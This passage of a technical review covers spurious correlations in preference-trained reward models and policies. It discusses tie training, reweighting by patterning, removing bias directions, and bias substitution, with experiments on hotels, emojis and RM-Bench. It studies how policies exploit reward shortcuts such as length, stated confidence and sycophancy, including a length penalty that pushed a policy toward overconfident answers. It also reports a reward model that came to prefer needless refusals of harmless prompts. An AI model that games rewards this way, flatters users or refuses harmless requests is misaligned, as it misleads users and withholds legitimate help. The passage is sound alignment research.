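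The spurious weight does no harm as long as the feature keeps its old relation to quality. The average margin in the example is 0.53 × 0.4 + 0.53 × 0.4 = 0.43. If better responses later have less of the spurious feature, with an average difference of −0.4, the two terms cancel and the average margin is zero. Reinforcement learning can cause such a change by itself, because it trains the policy to produce responses that score well, and these may contain far more of the feature than the training pairs did.

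To test whether the result holds beyond log-linear models, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data in which a fixed random network had mixed the core and spurious features. When they reversed the spurious correlations in the test data, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was relying on the spurious features. The setup favored the shortcut unusually strongly, because one spurious feature measured quality with much less noise than the core features did.

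### Pairs with no right answer

More data can help if it comes from a different distribution. Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion from causal inference and recommend targeted interventions to make up for the limits of observational data. A developer can add pairs that reverse the association, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, or reweight the pairs already collected. Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features and picks the winner of each pair at random.

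Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used very similar pairs to inject a preference for bold text, but they always marked the bold version as chosen. With random labels, the same pairs train a model to have no preference. Suppose a model scores the bold version two points higher. Its loss is 0.13 when the bold version is marked as chosen and 2.13 when it is marked as rejected, an average of 1.13. A model that scores both versions equally has a loss of 0.69 either way. The two-point lead raises the loss on wrong guesses by more than it lowers the loss on right ones, so training shrinks the lead.

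In the equations, a tie has a core difference of zero, and its spurious difference is positive as often as negative. Ties therefore add nothing to the average differences or the cross-moment and only increase the spurious second moment. Adding 1 to the spurious second moment in the example, with the other terms unchanged, has the following effect.

| | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Core weight | 0.53 | 0.69 |
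| Spurious weight | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Effect of one spurious unit on relative probability at β = 0.1 | ×207 | ×10 |
| Average margin, as in training | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Average margin, spurious difference reversed | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Adding one tie for every ordinary pair would produce this change if the ties differed in the spurious feature about as much as ordinary pairs do. If the differences were twice as large, one tie for every four pairs would be enough, because the second moment depends on the square of the difference. The core weight rises because the model relies less on the spurious feature for predictions that the core feature can also make. With more ties, the core weight would approach 0.8, its value in a model with only the core feature.

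The average margin on the original distribution falls slightly, so a developer who looks only at accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source may conclude that the ties made the model worse.

### Making ties

When a developer knows the spurious feature, a program can often produce ties by changing that feature in a response. *Selective Tie Learning* takes the chosen response from an ordinary pair, changes its spurious features, and pairs the two versions. The edited version is labeled the winner in half of these pairs, so traces of the editing don't predict the label, unlike in Bharadwaj and colleagues' reversed pairs.

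*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the original paper, suggests two ways to get ties without first listing the spurious features. Annotators can mark two answers as equally good, a judgment that some companies apparently already collect but leave out of training. A language model can also change an answer in many ways while keeping its quality, and annotators can then check the result. Training on ties reduces reliance on any spurious feature that differs between the two answers, even one that nobody has identified.

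### Choosing which ties to use

A tie affects the policy only if the policy prefers one of its two responses. Averaged over both possible labels, the gradient for a tie with spurious difference d and margin m is

(β/2) × tanh(m/2) × d.

The push is almost eight times as strong at m = 2 as at m = 0.2, and it is zero at m = 0. Ties therefore have no further effect once the preference is gone, whereas too many reversed pairs can make a model prefer responses without the feature.

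Moya, Matlia and colleagues measure reliance by the average square of the spurious part of the margin. A tie's influence is the predicted reduction in this quantity when the tie joins the training data:

influence = (1/N) × (gradient of reliance) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the tie's loss),

where N is the number of ordinary pairs and H is the curvature of the DPO loss, which determines how far the weights move in response to a push. A tie has a large influence if the model strongly prefers one version and the resulting push goes against the existing reliance. Some ties have negative influence and make reliance worse, because a push on one combination of spurious features can increase the weight on another.

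For small changes, the influences of several ties add up, so the best set of k ties is the k with the largest influence. This is no longer exact when the set is large, because training on one tie can shrink the margin on another.

Calculating influence for a language model takes a lot of compute. A rule that needs less compute ranks ties by the absolute size of the margin m, which requires only the two responses' probabilities under the trained policy and the reference model. If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution shaped like that of the ordinary pairs, the expected influence is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). By this formula, a tie with a margin of 2 has about 76 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.2.

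Moya, Matlia and colleagues added ties one at a time and retrained a log-linear model, for which they could calculate influence exactly. The predicted changes in reliance on the shortcut had a relative error of 4.2%, and the predicted direction was right for 99.8% of ties. Choosing 100 ties by margin gave the same accuracy under reversed correlations as choosing about 300 at random.

### Hotels and emojis

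Moya and colleagues tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with descriptions of imaginary hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size, street number and other spurious details correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 training pairs. The test pairs kept, removed or reversed this correlation. Ties made up 30% of the training data in the last two rows.

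| Training data | Relation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ little in the spurious details | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties that differ greatly in them | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The two kinds of ties added the same amount of data, so the ten-point difference between them on reversed pairs can't come from extra training. In a separate series of runs, a training set with 10% ties gained 11.4 points, about half of the 22.3 points gained with 50% ties.

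The last row is odd because a model that ignored the spurious details would do equally well in all three tests. Accuracy on reversed pairs can also rise because a model has learned the opposite shortcut. As a check, *Selective Tie Learning* therefore reports accuracy with the relation removed, where a shortcut in either direction doesn't help.

Its hotel test was harder, with a separate profile for each hotel and seven spurious details. Without ties, the same Llama model chose correctly in 30.5% of reversed pairs and 73.4% of pairs with the relation removed. In a second task, the safe response to a harmful request was always the preferred one, and a program inserted up to eight small blue diamond emojis into each response. The safe response had more emojis in about 97.5% of training pairs. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had no emojis. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs and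 a pool of 2,000 ties.

| Ties added | Hotels: removed | Hotels: reversed | Emojis: removed | Emojis: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 74.6% | 77.5% | 59.3% |
| 500 by margin | 92.9% | 92.1% | 81.3% | 68.4% |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 95.3% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

Selection by margin took less compute than selection by influence, and did about as well on hotels and better on emojis. With all the ties, accuracy on ordinary hotel pairs stayed at 98%, but accuracy on ordinary emoji pairs fell from 96.1% to 92.6%. The emoji model still did 17 points worse when the relation was reversed, so it still partly relied on the emojis.

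A larger model, Qwen3-4B, was no less prone to the shortcut. It got 12.7% of the reversed hotel pairs right without ties, 27.2% with 500 random ties and 62.6% with 500 ties chosen by margin. These figures come from a single run.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues also tried adding ties to a model that had already finished preference training, which would save a developer from starting again. With all 2,000 ties, the Llama model's accuracy on reversed hotel pairs rose to 80.2%, compared with 95.3% for a fresh start. Its average squared margin on new ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas a fresh start reduced it to 0.5. The continued model chose the better hotel more often but was no less sensitive to the spurious details, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

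The hotel data also show why a model might rely on spurious details. Each hotel's quality included a random component that its profile didn't state, and the spurious details tracked total quality. They therefore helped predict which hotel would win, and even a perfect learner would have used them on the training distribution.

### Assumptions that may fail

The theory requires a clean division between core and spurious features, which is easy to make for blue diamonds but hard for length. Labeling a full explanation and a shortened one as a tie would teach the model to ignore whatever the shorter version left out. Selecting ties by influence or margin still works on any suitable pool, but the pools in the experiments came from editing features known to be spurious.

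An edit must also leave quality unchanged, and somebody has to judge whether it did. Suppose an annotator lets 100 extra words make up for one small error. The pairs this annotator labels as ties will often match a longer answer with an error against a shorter one without. Training on them teaches the model to trade accuracy for length at the same rate. In the comments on the LessWrong post, a reader raised a similar worry about responses that merely look good. The respondent conceded that ties can't improve a model beyond the best judgment available, although ties from careful judges can still reduce reliance on cues that fool only hasty ones.

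Small errors in judging ties matter less. In a log-linear simulation by Moya and colleagues, ties whose core features differed slightly still reduced reliance on spurious features, because the spurious features differed much more. It is not known how large a difference in core features the method can tolerate in general. When there are several spurious features, the proof that ties help also requires that the ties don't change the other weights in a way that strengthens the causes of spurious reliance.

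Language models aren't log-linear in a fixed set of features, because training can change the features. Margins also grow beyond the range where the approximation is accurate. The theory predicts that models normally learn spurious weights, but *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* found that models often, but not always, did worse when the share of spuriously correlated training data rose from 10% to 90%. It also found that preference methods such as DPO were relatively robust on mathematical tasks. The evidence for ties in language models comes from models with at most four billion parameters and from features that the researchers planted, so the effect of ties on ordinary preference data is still unknown.

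## What happens when one shortcut is removed

Correcting for one shortcut often changes how a reward model treats other features. Length balancing and ties both change which pairs the model trains on. A developer can also reweight the pairs, edit a finished reward model, or penalize several features during training.

### Reweighting the training pairs

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied a method called patterning to the Skywork preference data. The method calculates a weight for each training pair, aimed at producing a desired change in benchmark results.

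They first trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B in the usual way. They then sampled many sets of parameters that were close to the trained ones and reasonably good on the training data. For each set, they recorded the loss on the training pairs and on the three splits of RM-Bench. Style favours the correct response on RM-Bench's Easy pairs and the incorrect one on its Hard pairs.

Suppose that the versions with a low loss on a certain training pair also tend to have a low loss on the Hard split. Giving that pair more weight should then improve the model on Hard. A covariance across the sampled versions measures this:

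susceptibility(pair, split) = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss).

A negative value means that more weight on the pair lowers the loss on the split. Three splits and 74,508 pairs give a matrix χ with three rows and 74,508 columns. Wang and colleagues set a target of (2, −1, −2) for the changes in Easy, Normal and Hard loss, so they deliberately aimed to make the model worse on Easy. The smallest change in the weights that meets this target, to a first approximation, gives

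weight = 1 + 250 × (χ⁺ × target),

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ. They picked the target and the factor of 250 after trying several combinations, then trained a new reward model on the weighted pairs. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. The changes are far too large for the approximation to be accurate, so the calculation supplies only a direction, and retraining has to show whether it works.

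The table gives accuracy before and after patterning, in percent, averaged over five runs.

| RM-Bench subset | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Harmful prompts | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Harmless prompts that sound alarming | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
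| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

The overall Hard score rose by 14.2 points and the Easy score fell by 14.0. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits, so much of the original model's Easy score came from style, and the fall is not a defect in itself. The effect of style fell from 1.13 to 0.38, as measured by the log-odds calculation used earlier for RM-Bench.

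The improvement was uneven. Chat accounted for nine of the 14 points gained on Hard, while the preference for richer style in code did not change. Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success. The score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by only 1.4 points, but they had consulted it when choosing the target, so it was not an independent test either.

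### A side effect traced to 2,112 pairs

The largest loss was on harmless prompts that sound alarming, where the incorrect response is a needless refusal. Accuracy on these prompts fell by 44.1 points on Easy. It also fell by 16.8 points on Normal, where the styles match, so losing the advantage from style doesn't explain the whole drop. The effect of style in this subset went from +1.08 to −1.01, which means the model went from preferring richer responses to preferring plainer ones about as strongly.

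Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which a long answer beats a short refusal, so they searched the data for stock refusal phrases. They found 3,466 pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal. These had an average weight of 0.51, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. The average was 0.27 for the 2,112 pairs in which the chosen answer was more than twice as long as the refusal. About 580 of those (27%) had negative weights, which means they now favoured the refusal over the answer. A comparison with other pairs of similar lengths suggests that length explains roughly 60% of the reduction in weight.

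To test the explanation, they set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained. The drop on Easy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the drop on Normal from 16.8 to 4.5. Hard still gained 14.6 points overall. Fewer than 3% of the training pairs therefore caused most of the damage. In those pairs, the longer response also showed the intended behaviour, so weakening what the model learned about length also weakened what it learned about needless refusals.

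A finer target, with a separate loss for each of the five RM-Bench subsets, avoided most of this damage. Easy accuracy on the alarming but harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points, and the overall Hard score still rose by 10.2. But the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points, three times as much as before, and 18% of the pairs had their labels swapped.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, but the weights can be reused within a model family. The original weights raised the Hard score by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 2.8 points, less than twice its standard error.

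### Removing a direction from a finished reward model

Another remedy takes less work and leaves the training unchanged. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. *One Bias After Another* looks for a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to an unwanted feature and removes it from h.

For length, the method takes the average h for verbose correct answers to mathematics questions, subtracts the average for concise ones, and scales the difference to length 1. If p is the resulting direction, the edited representation is

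h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, nothing remains along p. The reward model then computes its score from h′, with no retraining.

The edit reduced both the old DeBERTa model's preference for padding and the newer models' bias against it. DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The edit also reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models and the bias towards certain answer positions in three of them.

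Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing all the directions together gave the same result. The paper reports that this is no worse than the original within a margin of five points. That margin is generous because five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

In a more demanding test, the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8% and improved the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval for four of the five reward models. However, the researchers built a new direction from AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so this result doesn't show that one direction works for all kinds of prompts.

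Removing too much can destroy useful information. In one test, each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. The table shows the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it could identify the correct answer.

| Reward model | Unmodified | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
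| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Removing the direction completely doubled the correlation for the Qwen model but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models. In the Llama models, the direction evidently encoded information about which answers were right as well as a general tendency to favor confident ones. A developer has to tune the strength of the removal separately for each model, which requires questions with known answers.

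The method did not work on two biases. The first was agreement with the user. When the prompt included a user's wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise answer correctly, reward models favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other losses. The second was a preference for text typical of particular language models, which probably has no single direction to remove.

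### Training against several features at once

If removing one feature leaves the others in place, an obvious response is to target many at once. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B to be insensitive to a list of features. They used a program to measure length and vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o to rate qualities such as sycophancy.

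They made two changes to the Bradley–Terry loss. The first subtracts a small amount from the score gap when the two responses have similar features, so the model learns slightly more from pairs in which those features can't explain the choice. The subtraction never exceeds 0.1, which changes a pair's gradient by at most 11%. The second adds a penalty,

penalty = λ × Σ (correlation of reward with feature j in the batch)²,

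summed over all the features. GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity are also on the list. This is an odd choice, because a good reward model should track helpfulness.

On RM-Bench, the trained model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but its accuracy still fell from 90.6% on Easy to 76.3% on Normal and 46.9% on Hard. The log-odds calculation puts the effect of style at 1.20, slightly higher than in the Gemma model before patterning.

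The form of the penalty may reconcile the two results. It measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while RM-Bench compares responses to the same prompt. Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, a model can cancel the batch correlation by scoring every response lower on prompts that tend to get long answers, and still prefer the longer response to each prompt. Markdown is another possible explanation, since the features Ye and colleagues describe don't include it.

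The method averaged 71.0% on RM-Bench, just above the best earlier model in the comparison. Ye and colleagues also report that policies trained or selected with it had higher win rates than those from three other reward models and gave answers of moderate length.

### When the pressure moves to another feature

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that suppressing one bias can lead optimization to exploit another that correlates with it. A policy under a length penalty has to drop some words, and expressions of doubt are easy to drop. Reward models also tend to penalize hedging, so both the length penalty and the reward model favor responses that sound more certain.

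The paper tests this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning against Skywork-Llama-8B, with

reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100).

The experiment used three values of λ, with each run repeated four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the strongest penalty. The third row gives the probability that the model's stated confidence is higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one.

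| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates correct from incorrect | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

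It is less clear that the policy traded length for confidence. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, but the length penalty may have lowered accuracy directly, for instance by discouraging useful steps before the answer. A run that penalized length and also removed the reward model's preference for confidence would help separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered, the original drop was likely caused by the policy shifting toward confidence.

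The result is also harder to interpret because the reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, already penalized padding in the mathematics test described earlier. A fixed penalty per token may therefore have created a strong bias towards short answers instead of removing one towards long answers. The experiment clearly shows that a length penalty can cause harm that goes unnoticed. It is weaker evidence about what happens after a well-measured correction, and it covers only one small policy and one reward model.

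The researchers also looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. Pressure towards short answers could therefore favour sycophancy, but the penalized 3B model showed no significant increase.

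### What a fixed test set can't show

According to the paper's main theorem, no score on a benchmark with a fixed set of responses, such as RM-Bench or RewardBench 2, can show whether a correction succeeded, shifted the policy onto another spurious feature, or went too far and made the answers worse. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response.

The proof uses a simple case in which a reward model adds up length, a second spurious feature and true quality with equal weight. The correction removes length. If the features follow a normal distribution among the starting policy's responses, the average of any other feature j in the optimized policy changes by

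−Cov(length, j) / β.

So everything that correlates with length changes with it. The table shows the formula's results for four starting policies, with β = 1 and every feature's variance equal to 1.

| Correlation of length with second feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
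| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows differ only in the starting policy. They all use the same reward model, correction and test set, so every benchmark score is the same too.

In the row labelled substitution, the second spurious feature becomes less common, which a developer might welcome. The paper's definition covers a change in either direction, although its name for the problem suggests an increase. The proof could easily use a negative correlation, which would produce an increase.

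A more important assumption is that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do, a developer who knows β can reweight them by exp(r / β) to estimate how the optimized policy will behave. The paper grants this but notes that the estimate is unreliable when optimization favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes.

A correction can also change how far the policy moves by shrinking or stretching the reward model's scores. Halving every score, for example, leaves the model's ranking accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β.

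A companion theorem states that tests can distinguish the outcomes if they measure true quality and every spurious feature in the outputs of the policies trained before and after the correction. This is nearly true by definition, because the paper defines the outcomes by those measurements. In practice, accuracy on questions with known answers has to stand in for true quality. No list of features is complete, so, as the paper acknowledges, the tests can rule out substitution only among the features measured.

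Its practical advice is still sound. It recommends testing a corrected reward model with at least two starting policies, by picking the best of several answers or by doing a short training run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. Wang and colleagues report only benchmark scores for their reward models, so we don't know how a policy trained on the patterned model would behave.

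A re-test of an existing correction, which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it, shows the problem in real reward models. With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length in five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation was negative after correction in the four newer models, and in three of them it was stronger than before. When one of the corrected models picked the best of several answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

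### The survey of 30 works

*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on correcting reward biases and finds that none reports enough evidence to certify success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in re-tests run for *Reward Bias Substitution*. Twelve others tested a policy and found an improvement but didn't report changes in a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on a policy's quality.

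The claim is that evidence is missing, not that 30 corrections failed. A single bad setting puts a work among the five, which include the study by Singhal and colleagues even though balancing by length gave better answers on Stack Exchange. The standard is also very strict, because it allows no change in any other spurious feature beyond the margin of error. For the 12 works that found better answers, the open question is whether the improvement came with a side effect, and a developer may reasonably accept a small one. The 13 works without a policy test have a more serious gap, since they don't show whether the answers got better or worse.
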